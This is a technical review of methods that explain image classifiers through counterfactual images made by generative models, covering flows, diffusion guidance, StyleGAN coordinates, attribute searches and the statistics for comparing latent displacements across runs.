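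1. "Lifting" runs the flow backwards with the current label, which should remove the information about the class and keep everything else, such as handwriting style.
2. "Landing" runs the flow forwards with the target label, which adds the features of the target class.

Small steps only partly replace the class information, so the method repeats the pair until the classifier's label changes. This keeps the result close to the original. The method needs only the classifier's labels, so a person can act as the classifier.

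On handwritten digits, the method reached the target label in 98.7% of cases, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search in the same autoencoder and 94.2% for an autoencoder that takes the class as an input. The researchers attribute the gradient search's lower rate to vanishing gradients. The new method also changed the digits less, altering the area a digit covers by 17% on average, compared with 25% and 26% for the other two.

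Cao and colleagues also tested whether the new images resembled the target class, using galaxy images and two classifiers, a weak one trained on 20% of the data and a stronger one trained on all of it. When the search stopped soon after the weak classifier's prediction changed, the stronger classifier assigned the target label to only 47% of the images. They then added more of the target class by making each landing slightly longer than the lifting before it. After 25 such rounds, the figure rose to 82%, but the images were less similar to the originals.

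The more typical galaxies were better training data. They raised the weak classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, whereas the images near its decision boundary lowered it to 79.7%. The images near the boundary are more informative for auditing the weak classifier, because they show how small a change can alter its answer. The flow, like the cluster centres of Jiang and colleagues, can also add features that the classifier ignores.

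Flows can also work on pixels. Sevellec and colleagues train a flow to move an image towards the target class. Because it works directly on the image, it avoids the errors of compressing and decoding.

### Guiding large pretrained models

*SCE-LITE-HQ* uses pretrained generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs, without further training. It does train a copy of the classifier, which imitates the original's predictions but has smoother gradients. These gradients guide the search. To get a second, different counterfactual, the method blocks edits to the regions that the first one changed.

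The researchers counted a changed answer as "non-adversarial" if a smoothed copy of the classifier changed its answer too. For blond hair, 86.7% of changed answers were non-adversarial, compared with 62.5% to 73.3% for three earlier diffusion methods (ACE, DiME and FastDiME) and 100% for SCE, which trains a generator for each dataset. Using the original classifier's gradients instead of the copy's lowered the rate to 44.4%. Part of this drop probably comes from the measure, since the copy that guides the search and the one used to judge the result have the same kind of training.

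For a more direct test, the researchers trained a hair-colour classifier on faces in which most blond people were women and most dark-haired people were men. The search gave blond women masculine features and dark-haired men feminine ones but left the men's hair dark, so the classifier was evidently using gender as a substitute for hair colour. In a similar test with tissue images, malignant samples came from one hospital and benign samples from another. Retraining the classifier with the counterfactuals removed 47.9% of its errors, compared with 22.2% for SCE, the next best method.

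The search took 0.66 seconds per image, compared with 1.76 for FastDiME and 25 to 32 for the other methods. It also worked on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, where it found a link between blond hair and blue eyes that FastDiME missed at a lower resolution.

### When the classifier and the generator pull apart

The classifier's gradient can point against the direction in which the generator is moving. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, measure this in a latent flow model, where the velocity v gives the generator's direction explicitly. Let u be the push from the classifier. If u points partly against v, they split it into a part parallel to v and a part at right angles to it, and shrink only the parallel part, multiplying it by 1 − β:

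β = −cos(u, v)/0.5, limited to between 0 and 1

For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (−1, 2), the parallel part is (−1, 0), the cosine is −0.45 and β is 0.89, so the push becomes about (−0.11, 2). In the experiments the conflict was usually much milder, and the method kept 83% to 89% of the opposing part. By the formula, the cosines were about −0.06 to −0.08, so the classifier typically pushed almost at right angles to the flow.

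A mask limits where the image can change. Zeng and colleagues set the mask at each step using Grad-CAM, a heatmap of the regions that contribute to a class score. For smiles, they take the top 5% of pixels, keep the largest connected patch, and add a margin. In the final image, everything outside the mask comes from the original photograph.

On celebrity faces, the method changed the classifier's "smile" prediction in 99.6% of cases, with an FID of 2.18. MaskDiME, a strong pixel-based method, had an FID of 2.51 and took 2.5 times as long. Two other latent methods had FIDs of 7.56 and 13.6. The second of these keeps only the classifier gradients that agree with how the generator represents the class. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, the new method had a lower FID than the latent methods, but RCSB, another pixel-based method, did even better.

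Both parts of the method contributed. Keeping all of the opposing push raised the FID on smiles to 4.47, while removing all of it gave an FID of 3.66 and lowered the success rate to 95.6%. Without copying the original pixels, the FID was 3.52, worse than MaskDiME's, so some of the realism comes from reusing most of a real photograph.

Copying the pixels also guarantees that nothing outside the mask changes. Zeng and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the mask is in the right place. If the classifier relies on something the heatmap misses, the counterfactual can't reveal it.

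The amount of starting noise also matters. The default mix was 60% image and 40% noise. With 80% image, the success rate fell to 86.4%. With 40% image, it rose to 99.9%, but the average number of attributes that changed went from 1.3 to 3.3. Someone who saw only the images made with the 40% setting might conclude that the classifier relies on more features than it does.

### One text embedding for a whole dataset

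All of these methods search separately for each image. *Instructing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Classifier-Guided Semantic Optimization* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CASO, which instead learns one embedding for each class of an attribute, such as "mustache", and uses it in place of a text prompt. CASO adds noise to a training image, uses the embedding to estimate the clean image, and scores the estimate with a classifier. It then adjusts the embedding to raise the score for the class, while a second loss keeps the result close to the original. CASO needs only 100 to 200 images if the classifier is already trained.

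The resulting embedding resembles the shared directions for GANs. The guidance weight controls the edit's strength, and a negative weight reverses the edit, so the embedding for bushy eyebrows can also make eyebrows sparse. Chang and colleagues argue mathematically that the embedding makes the edited images match the class average in the classifier's last layer. If so, the embedding will include whatever usually accompanies the attribute in the classifier's training data.

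They compared the edits with those of six other methods using LPIPS, a measure of visible difference. Adding a mustache gave an LPIPS of 0.13, against 0.17 for the next best method. Making faces look older gave 0.16, while two methods that rely on text prompts scored 0.10 and 0.11. A low LPIPS can also mean that an edit hardly worked, so judging the edits also requires a measure of whether they succeeded.

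### A path instead of a vector

| Method | What the search changes | What is left to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | starting noise | one noise vector per image |
| Augustin and colleagues | starting noise and text embeddings | one noise vector and two embeddings per step |
| Cao and colleagues | latent embedding, by repeated lifting and landing | a series of embeddings per image |
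| *SCE-LITE-HQ* | every noisy state | a series of states and masks per image |
| Zeng and colleagues | velocity at every step | a series of states and masks per image |
| Chang and colleagues | text-side embedding | one embedding per attribute class |

A series of states is harder to compare across runs than a single displacement. Suppose two searches start from the same photograph with different noise, ε₁ and ε₂. Their states differ by b_t(ε₁ − ε₂) even if neither search has changed anything. For pure noise with 16,384 values, this difference has a length of about 181, which can hide the edit.

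Using the same noise removes this difference, but the edit's size still depends on the noise level. If an edit changes the clean latent from z₀ to z₀′, the state at noise level t changes by a_t(z₀′ − z₀), so the same edit is twice as long at a_t = 0.8 as at a_t = 0.4. The noise level also affects what an update can change. Chang and colleagues change eyebrows in the last third of the denoising process, but have to start near the beginning to turn one species into another.

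The clean latents at the end of each run are easier to compare because they contain no added noise. But Stable Diffusion's latent is a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four values each, so it encodes where things are as well as what they look like. Adding the same smile to a face on the left of one picture and to a face on the right of another changes different coordinates, so the two displacements can have a dot product of zero.

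## Which latent dimensions carry the effect?

A displacement records how far a search moved each latent dimension, and it is natural to suppose that the largest entries matter most. But the effect of an entry also depends on how strongly the score responds to that dimension. Take the earlier made-up example, logit = 2z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 1 with z₃ unused, and suppose a search ends with the displacement (0.5, −1, 3):

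| Dimension | Entry | Change in the logit if only this dimension moves |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.5 | +1 |
| z₂ | −1 | −0.5 |
| z₃ | 3 | 0 |

The smallest entry produces the entire rise, and the largest does nothing.

A single step of plain gradient ascent moves each latent dimension in proportion to its gradient, so the dimensions that move most are those to which the classifier's score is locally most sensitive. But most searches take many steps, and many use the optimiser Adam, whose first step moves every dimension with a nonzero gradient by about the same distance. Added noise and penalties for unrealistic images can also move dimensions that have no effect on the score.

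The choice of units can also change which dimension appears to have the larger effect. Suppose dimension A raises the logit by 0.5 per unit and has a standard deviation of 4 across ordinary images, while dimension B raises it by 1.5 per unit and has a standard deviation of 0.5. B has three times the effect of A per unit, but an increase of one standard deviation raises the logit by 2 for A and 0.75 for B.

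The direct test is to change one dimension, keep the others fixed, generate the new image and score it with the classifier. The gradient gives a quick estimate of the result, but the estimate is only reliable for small steps.

### StyleSpace

The test is easiest to interpret when each coordinate controls one visible attribute. StyleSpace comes closer to this than StyleGAN2's other latent spaces. The generator computes it from the 512 numbers of the intermediate embedding w, using a separate linear map plus a constant for each layer. For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, StyleSpace has 9,088 coordinates, called channels: 6,048 control the strength of individual feature maps, and 3,040 affect only colour.

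Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, measured how far each coordinate is tied to a single facial attribute, on a scale where 1 is perfect. StyleSpace scored 0.75, the intermediate space 0.54 and the space of random input vectors 0.31. They think StyleSpace scored higher because each of its channels affects one feature map, whereas a coordinate of the intermediate space affects whole layers.

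To find the channels for an attribute such as grey hair, they took 1,000 generated faces that clearly had it. For each face and channel, they subtracted the channel's average over all generated faces and divided by its standard deviation. They then ranked the channels by

θ = |μ|/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these differences over the 1,000 faces. A channel ranks high if grey-haired faces differ from the average consistently and in the same direction.

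For 16 of the 26 attributes examined, at least one of the attribute's 30 highest-ranked channels controlled it by itself. For 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel did. No single channel controlled the other ten attributes, including "young" and "chubby", which usually combine several visible changes.

The ranking measures how images differ, not what changing a channel does to them. If grey-haired people in the training photographs often wear glasses, a channel for glasses can rank high for grey hair. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by looking at the edited images. That check isn't enough to explain a classifier, because the classifier may not respond to a change that people can see.

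The 9,088 values normally come from only 512 numbers, so changing one channel alone also gives the generator a combination that didn't occur in training. Wu and colleagues' single-channel edits looked clean, but when they fitted all the channels freely to a photograph, later edits tended to produce artefacts.

### Training a generator for one classifier

A standard GAN can leave out details that a classifier needs, and then no latent coordinate will reveal them. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which trains a new StyleGAN2 for each classifier. For each training image x:

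1. An encoder turns x into an embedding w.
2. The method appends the classifier's output C(x) to w.
3. The generator maps the combined vector into StyleSpace and produces an image x′.
4. The training losses reward x′ for looking realistic, resembling x and receiving the same classifier output as x.

The loss for the classifier output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

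D(C(x′)‖C(x)) = Σ C_y(x′) · ln(C_y(x′)/C_y(x))

where the sum runs over the classes y. If the classifier gives a retina scan a 0.9 probability of disease and gives its reconstruction only 0.5, the loss is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It falls to zero when the probabilities match. A generator that blurs away the signs of disease therefore incurs a loss even if the missing details cover few pixels.

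### The AttFind search

StylEx's second part, AttFind, searches for the coordinates that lower a class's score most. It starts with a set of images that the classifier assigns to one class, such as "cat":

1. For each image, change one StyleSpace coordinate in one direction, generate the result and record how far the "cat" logit falls.
2. Do the same in the other direction, and repeat for every coordinate.
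3. Average the falls over the images.
4. Discard any coordinate for which both directions lower the logit on average.
5. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average fall.
6. Remove the images whose logit fell by more than a threshold t, because this coordinate already explains them.
7. Return to step 3 with the remaining images, until none are left or the list is long enough.

Using logits keeps images with saturated probabilities from appearing unresponsive. Discarding coordinates that lower the score when moved in either direction helps exclude changes that merely spoil the image, but it can also exclude real effects. For example, if a classifier gives its highest "cat" score to pupils of medium size, both larger and smaller pupils will lower the score.

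Removing explained images keeps the list from filling up with near-duplicates. Suppose there are ten images of faces that the classifier calls old. Coordinates A and B both remove glasses, and C changes the eyebrows:

| Coordinate | Fall in six images with glasses | Fall in four without | Average over all ten | Average after removing the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0 | 1.80 | (selected) |
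| B | 2.9 | 0 | 1.74 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 2.0 |

AttFind selects C after A and leaves out B, even though B has a larger overall effect than C, because B explains the same images as A. It scores C only on the images that A left unexplained, so the finished list does not rank dimensions by overall effect.

The search requires a lot of computation. With 9,088 coordinates, two directions and 250 images, steps 1 and 2 generate about 4.5 million images. Later rounds only compute new averages.

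### Flip rates

The StylEx researchers then changed up to ten of the top attributes in each of 1,000 randomly chosen images and counted how often the classifier's answer flipped. They compared StylEx with two alternatives that use a standard StyleGAN2. One selects coordinates with Wu and colleagues' method, which is based on differences between the classes, and the other uses AttFind.

| Classifier | StylEx | Standard GAN, AttFind | Standard GAN, selection by difference |
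|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Diseased leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cats | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats/dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

For faces, nearly all of the improvement came from selecting coordinates by their measured effect. The standard generator already produced the relevant features, so training it with the classifier added less than one percentage point. For retinas, selection made no difference without training with the classifier, because the standard generator produced only healthy-looking eyes. For wild cats and leaves, both selection and training with the classifier helped.

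Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes rarely flipped the classifier's decision, even with the special training. Changing 40 flipped it for 94% of the images.

### Recognisable attributes that don't matter

A user study tested whether people could recognise the top six attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute and then chose which of two more animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right half the time.

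| Classifier | Standard GAN, selection by difference | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Diseased leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| Cats/dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% |

For the leaf images, people recognised both sets of attributes about equally well, but StylEx's attributes flipped the classifier's decision on 91.2% of the images and the others on only 14.6%. Attributes can look clear and consistent, and even differ between healthy and diseased leaves, while having little effect on the classifier. AttFind flipped 58.2% with the same type of standard generator. The generator could therefore produce features that affected the classifier, but selecting attributes by how much they differed between healthy and diseased leaves had missed many of them.

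Other participants described each change in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. The descriptions all had a word in common for all but one of the StylEx coordinates, but for fewer than half of the coordinates selected by difference.

Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt StylEx in different software. They loaded the original trained weights, ran AttFind on 250 faces and found the same top four attributes for age as the original study: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. Their user study also matched the original closely, with 94% of answers correct for gender and 97.8% for age. These results support AttFind and the readability of the attributes it finds, but the team lacked the time to test whether training with the classifier helps. Training from scratch was unstable,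 and some runs failed to converge.

In a ranking for a single face, adding glasses came first, followed by white hair, neck coverage and a receding hairline. Skin pigmentation and eyebrow thickness, which led the average ranking, weren't in this face's top five.

### Starting from the classifier's units

While AttFind changes the generator's coordinates, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, change the classifier's internal units and use a generator to show what they represent. Their main classifier, ResNet-50, has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. They generated 5,000 images per class with StyleGAN-XL, a GAN that covers all ImageNet classes, and recorded the unit activations for each image. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the generator's embedding w from the activations.

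To study one unit, they change its activation, convert the result to w, generate an image and give it to the classifier. This is more informative than reading the unit's weight in the final layer. The weight shows how the unit affects the logit when nothing else changes, but the new image can change many other units. The regression needs little computation, and neither the generator nor the classifier has to be retrained.

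The researchers tested every unit on 100 images from each of five dog breeds and called a unit relevant to a breed if it changed the breed's probability by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to only one breed and a few to several. A unit relevant to most breeds changed features such as colour and snout length. No single unit was relevant to the border collie.

That last result could mean that the border collie's score depends on many units together. It could also come from saturation, because the test used probabilities. Repeating the test with logits would help distinguish these explanations.

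Wehrheim and colleagues also measured how specific each unit's visual effect was. They divided each generated dog into nine labelled parts, such as ears and legs, and recorded the change in each part's area. If x is the list of k changes, its sparsity is

s = (√k − |x|₁/|x|₂)/(√k − 1)

where |x|₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and |x|₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With nine parts, s is 1 if only one part changes and 0 if all change equally. Most units had low sparsity, but a few changed almost only the legs, eyes or ears. This measures what a unit does to the image, and a unit with a very specific effect could still have little influence on the prediction.

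The method has so far worked only with generated images. It also doesn't extend to vision transformers, whose units represent separate regions of an image.

### Starting from a list of words

The name DiffEx refers to two unrelated methods. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2025) uses text attributes instead of latent coordinates. A vision-language model generates a hierarchical list of attributes from example images. For birds, one branch runs from beak to beak shape to values such as "hooked" or "curved". A text-guided editor based on Stable Diffusion adds each attribute to a set of images, and the classifier scores the results.

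Testing every combination would take too long, so the method uses a beam search:

1. Score the broad groups, such as "mouth features", and keep the few with the largest influence above a threshold.
2. Add each group's sub-types, such as "beard", and score these too.
3. Keep a sub-type only if its influence is larger than its parent's.
4. Repeat down to the most specific level.

This saves computation, but the search never tests the sub-types of a group that scores low. For example, if a general edit to the mouth has no effect, the search would miss a particular beard style that has a large effect.

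*Explaining in Diffusion* changed its definition of influence between versions. Let Δᵢ be the change an edit causes in the logit of image i. The 2024 version averages the absolute changes, (1/N)Σ|Δᵢ|, while the published version takes the absolute value of the average, |(1/N)ΣΔᵢ|. If an edit raises the logit by 2 in half of the images and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its influence is 2 by the earlier formula and 0 by the later one. The earlier formula detects effects whose direction depends on the image, but random side effects of the editor also increase it, because absolute values can't cancel. The later formula lets random side effects cancel, but it can miss effects that vary in direction between images.

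Glasses lowered an age classifier's "young" score, and a collar made a pet more likely to be classified as a dog. The researchers suggest that dogs wore collars more often than cats did in the training photographs. The method also works with complex scenes, where adding a tractor or a dirt road raised the classifier's "rural" score.

Kazimi and colleagues asked people to identify the bird attribute shown in each explanation. Participants were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. As with the leaves, this kind of test measures how recognisable an attribute is, not how much it affects the classifier.

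The attributes come with names, so nobody has to work out what a coordinate does, which can require a specialist when the images are medical. But the search can only find attributes that the language model lists and the editor can draw. The list may omit a shortcut such as a faint scanner pattern, whereas a generator trained with the classifier could learn to reproduce it.

### Directions instead of coordinates

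In many latent spaces, individual coordinates have no special meaning. Rotating the axes of such a space changes every coordinate but not the images the generator can make, so a ranking of coordinates depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. One alternative is to learn a set of directions first and then rank those.

In *DiffEx*, Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) do this for microscope images of cells. They train a diffusion autoencoder, which is a diffusion model guided by an encoder's embedding of the image. Like StylEx, they include the classifier's output and a classifier loss. Small networks then learn the directions. Each network takes an image's embedding z and returns a step of fixed length, so its "direction" can vary between images. Training rewards each network for changing all images in a similar way and for changing them differently from the other networks.

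This training doesn't reward directions for changing the classifier's answer, and some of the ten directions the researchers learned for faces had no effect on a gender classifier. They therefore ranked the directions with a search like AttFind. The search shifts the images both ways along each direction, selects the direction with the largest average change in probability, and removes the images that direction explains before selecting the next. The top direction for faces shortened the hair, and another added makeup.

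In images of breast cancer cells treated with a toxic compound, three directions each reproduced a different part of the damage. One removed most of the cells, one removed the cytoplasm but kept some nuclei, and one pulled the nuclei together and dimmed the red channel. In a second dataset, where the treatment scatters a cell structure called the Golgi apparatus, all the directions produced the same change. The number of directions a method returns therefore can't be taken as the number of features the classifier uses. Bourou and colleagues suggest the directions matched because the images had only two colour channels.

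*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* rotates the axes. If labels are available, it aligns the new axes with named attributes. Otherwise, it uses the directions in which the embeddings vary most. On artificial images of a square, the second approach separated the square's brightness from the background's but mixed horizontal and vertical position. Diagonal axes describe position just as well, so the data alone can't determine which pair is right.

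To show what an axis v_k does, the method reverses the image's coordinate c_k along it:

z′ = z − 2c_k·v_k

Component reflection changes c_k to −c_k, leaves the other coordinates alone and decodes the result. How much an image changes depends on its c_k, and an image with c_k close to 0 hardly changes.

Reflection doesn't involve a classifier. To explain one, the method fits the linear approximation w·z described earlier to the classifier's score, then moves along each axis until the approximate score changes from w·z to −w·z. This change is the same for every axis, so the axes differ only in the distance required, which is 2|w·z|/|w·v_k| for axes of length 1. If w·z = 1, an axis with w·v_k = 0.5 requires a step of 4, while one with w·v_k = 0.01 requires a step of 200. A step of 200 would probably leave the region where the decoder makes realistic images.

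The edited images still need scoring by the original classifier, because the formula is only certain to reverse the prediction of the linear approximation. In a test on hair colour, only 42.0% of the edited images changed the predictions of both the original classifier and a copy trained from scratch, compared with 92.0% for SCE, which uses gradients. The researchers attribute the difference partly to detail lost in encoding and to steps that go outside the decoder's range. The method is faster, though, producing about 12 faces per second, while SCE took about 50 seconds for each.

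### When no coordinate is enough alone

A classifier's answer can flip when several coordinates change together, even if changing any one of them alone wouldn't flip it. In an example from *Explaining in Style*, changing each of three attributes of a diseased leaf raised the probability of "healthy" a little, and changing all three flipped the answer. StylEx finds such sets greedily. It changes the most influential coordinate, remeasures the others with that change in place, and repeats until the answer flips.

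A large joint effect doesn't necessarily mean that the attributes interact. Suppose an image has a logit of −3, and three changes each raise it by 1.2. One change takes the probability from 0.05 to 0.14, but all three take it to 0.65. The effects on the logit simply add up, and the probability magnifies the total because its curve is steeper in the middle. For two changes a and b, the interaction is

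Δ(a and b) − Δ(a) − Δ(b)

where each Δ is a change in the logit. Here it is zero for every pair.

Kazimi and colleagues found that changing lip colour or eye makeup alone barely affected the "young" score, while changing both made a face seem much younger. The 2024 version adds that grey hair and glasses together increased perceived age more than either did alone. The scores printed on their example images run from 0 to 1, so these effects could come from interactions between the attributes or from the shape of the probability curve.

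Real interactions can mislead a one-at-a-time test. Suppose a search has added two features, a and b, and the classifier's logit follows one of these rules:

| The logit rises by 3 if the image has | Effect of adding only a to the original | Effect of removing only a from the final image |
|---|---|---|
| both a and b | 0 | −3 |
| a, b or both | +3 | 0 |

Testing only from the original image would miss *a* in the first case, and testing only from the final image would miss it in the second. Running both tests only doubles the work and reveals both patterns.

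The greedy search can also miss two coordinates that have an effect only together, because neither has an effect on its own. Testing all pairs would solve this, but 9,088 coordinates form about 41 million pairs. It is more practical to test pairs among a few dozen candidates, such as the coordinates with the largest entries in a displacement known to flip the answer.

Larger combinations also make the images less realistic. Another replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained StylEx on three datasets at low resolution. Its results supported the original claims overall, but FID rose with the number of changed attributes. When a flip requires many changes, the loss of image quality may therefore cause part of the effect.

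### Chance findings among thousands of coordinates

Testing many coordinates can produce false discoveries by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 coordinates in two directions each, and accepts an average effect if a coordinate with no true effect would produce one at least that large only 1% of the time. Even if no coordinate has an effect, the researcher should expect 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 false discoveries.

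A coordinate may raise the logit in some images and lower it in others, so that its average effect over all possible images is zero. Its average in any particular sample will still be a little above or below zero, by chance, depending on which images were chosen. If the effect varies between images with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 images typically differs from the true value by about 0.1. If every true average is zero, the largest of 2,000 independent sample averages will then be about 0.34.

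The same process exaggerates real effects. A coordinate is more likely to rank first if its effect happened to be unusually large in the sample, so the top coordinate's measured effect tends to be larger than its true effect.

AttFind removes images once they are explained, so the coordinates it selects later are based on fewer images and are less reliable than the first few. If only 20 images remain, the typical error in an average rises from 0.1 to 0.22, and the largest of 2,000 averages would be about 0.77 by chance.

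One solution is to divide the 1% threshold by the 2,000 tests. The resulting threshold of 0.0005% reduces the expected number of false discoveries from 20 to 0.01, but it rejects many small real effects and doesn't correct the exaggerated effect sizes.

Measuring the selected coordinates again on fresh images solves both problems. The researcher fixes the ten best coordinates and their directions, then tests only those. At the same 1% threshold, ten coordinates with no effect would produce 0.1 false discoveries on average, and the new estimates aren't inflated by the selection. Testing ten coordinates on 1,000 fresh images takes only 10,000 edited images, compared with about 4.5 million for the original search.

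## How can latent embeddings from separate runs be compared?

Suppose twenty searches, each starting from a different face, all raise a classifier's "old" logit. If they all moved the latent embedding in much the same direction, a single explanation may cover all twenty. Otherwise, an explanation of one search may not apply to the rest.

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors u and v point the same way:

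cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u||v|)

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions, whatever the lengths of the vectors. A comparison of several runs can go as follows:

1. Use the same generator and the same latent space for every run. With a diffusion model, also fix the prompt, the sampler and the noise level.
2. Save the starting embedding, and the embedding and logit after every step.
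3. Choose a gain in logit, such as 2, and find the first step at which each run reached it.
4. Subtract the starting embedding from the embedding at that step to get the displacement.
5. Compare the displacements with each other and with those of control runs.

Comparing final embeddings instead of displacements would be misleading, because each final embedding includes its starting embedding. An embedding of 512 standard normal numbers has a length of about 22.6. If two runs start from the same embedding and move 5 units in unrelated directions, their final embeddings have a cosine of about 0.95, although their displacements have a cosine near 0. If two runs start from unrelated embeddings and make the same 5-unit move, their final embeddings have a cosine of about 0.05.

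Runs have to be compared at an equal gain in logit because a search can change different features as it continues. If one run stops after turning the hair grey, and another turns the hair grey and then adds wrinkles, their full displacements differ even though both runs did the same thing up to the point where the first stopped. Some runs may never reach the chosen gain. The researcher should count these as failures, since leaving them out would make the runs look more alike than they are.

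### The chance level

In a space with many dimensions, unrelated vectors are almost at right angles. If we rotate the space so that one of two random vectors points along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector, scaled to length 1. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.044 for 512 dimensions.

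The distribution is close to a bell curve, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates that over 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations, or between −0.13 and 0.13. But 100 runs form 4,950 pairs, so about 13 would fall outside that range by chance.

These figures assume that the vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, worked out what happens when they aren't. If the vectors vary more along some axes than others, with a standard deviation of σᵢ along axis i, the variance of the cosine is approximately

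Σσᵢ⁴ / (Σσᵢ²)²

Suppose 10 of 512 dimensions have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the cosine then rises from 0.044 to about 0.21, so a cosine of 0.3 between unrelated runs would not be unusual.

A shift common to all the vectors has a larger effect, because it moves the average cosine away from 0. If μ is the mean vector, the expected cosine is approximately

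|μ|² / (|μ|² + Σσᵢ²)

For example, suppose every displacement is the sum of the same vector of length 3 and an unrelated part of length about 4. The expected cosine between two displacements is then 9/25 = 0.36. That is eight standard deviations above zero by the simple formula, even if the shared vector has nothing to do with the classifier.

### Runs on a scrambled objective

Real searches tend to have both of these biases. The gradient that guides a search passes through the generator's Jacobian J, which stretches some latent directions and shrinks others regardless of the classifier. The optimiser, the penalties and the choice of starting points can add other biases.

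Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, measured such a bias in searches for images that strongly activate neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Each search showed a monkey images from a GAN with 4,096 latent numbers and used the neuron's responses to choose the next images. Over 264 experiments, the searches tended to travel farther along latent directions that change the image more, with a correlation of 0.319 among the 800 directions that change it most. Much of this correlation remained when the researchers repeated the searches from the same starting embeddings with random noise in place of the neuron's responses. It was 0.198 when the noise runs had the same number of steps as the real ones, and 0.223 when their embeddings had the same length as the real ones.

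The same kind of control gives a fair baseline for a classifier. The researcher repeats every run with the same starting embedding, optimiser, number of steps and penalties, but scrambles the objective. In a gradient-based search, one way to do this is to shuffle the weights of the classifier's final layer. The gradient still passes through the generator, so the control runs keep the bias from J, which purely random steps in latent space would lose. Matching the lengths of the displacements is also worthwhile, because a scrambled logit may rise at a different rate.

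The cosines between control runs show how large a cosine to expect by chance. Smith and colleagues describe a similar test for drugs, which compares the cosines within a group of related compounds to those in a large background collection. If 99% of control pairs have a cosine below 0.3, a cosine of 0.25 between two real runs is weak evidence of a shared feature, even though it is nearly six times the standard deviation for random vectors.

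A second set of controls can target other classes of the unaltered classifier. Wang and Ponce note that images with higher contrast usually activate neurons and network units more strongly. Runs for "old" and "smiling" might both raise contrast, so comparing them would show how much of the agreement among the "old" runs is specific to age.

### The metric tensor

Cosine similarity gives every latent dimension the same weight, but a long step in one dimension may change the image less than a short step in another. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, measured this difference with a metric tensor, a matrix H with one row and one column for each latent dimension. For a small step δ from an embedding z,

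(change in the image)² ≈ δᵀHδ

LPIPS measured the change by comparing the images' features in a trained network. With this distance, H = JᵀJ, where J describes how fast those features change with each latent dimension. If the distance is measured in pixels instead, J is the generator's Jacobian.

The eigenvectors of H are orthogonal directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the squared rate at which the image changes along it. In the seven types of image GAN that Wang and Ponce examined, the eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. Since the rates are the square roots of the eigenvalues, a small step along the weakest direction would have to be roughly 300 to 100,000 times as long as one along the strongest to change the image equally. In BigGAN, the strongest directions turned an animal's head or changed its size and distance, while weaker ones changed the background, shading or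 fine details.

Testing random directions does not reveal this unevenness. A random direction mixes all the eigenvectors, so its squared rate of change is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues. In n dimensions, the variance of this average across random directions is 2/(n + 2) times the variance of the eigenvalues, which is less than 1% for BigGAN's 256 dimensions.

H describes the area around one embedding, so it could vary across the latent space. To check this, Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors at one position and measured the squared rate of image change along each of them at a second position. They then correlated these measurements with the second position's own eigenvalues, using both the raw values and their logarithms.

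| Latent space | Dimensions | Directions that make up 99% of the eigenvalue total | Correlation of logarithms | Correlation of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 256 | 10 | 0.934 | 0.658 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 512 | 57 | 0.928 | 0.861 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, input space | 512 | 7 | 0.616 | 0.769 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, intermediate space | 512 | 153 | 0.891 | 0.838 |

BigGAN's correlation of 0.934 means that a direction with a strong or weak effect at one position usually has an effect of similar strength elsewhere. Wang and Ponce therefore average H over many positions and use the result for the whole space. The lower correlation of 0.658 depends mostly on the few largest eigenvalues, so the average H is more useful for separating strong directions from weak ones than for weighting the strongest precisely.

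### The null space

The many weak directions together form what Wang and Ponce call the null space. If v lies in it, G(z + v) looks almost the same as G(z), and adding v to a useful direction u makes little visible difference:

G(z + u + v) ≈ G(z + u)

Many latent directions can produce the same edit, because they can differ in null components, which barely change the image. Two searches may both add glasses, but the plain cosine between their displacements can be low if the displacements include different null components. Wang and Ponce took directions that another method had found in a 512-dimensional face GAN and kept only the parts along the 60 strongest eigenvectors. The resulting edits looked very similar to the originals.

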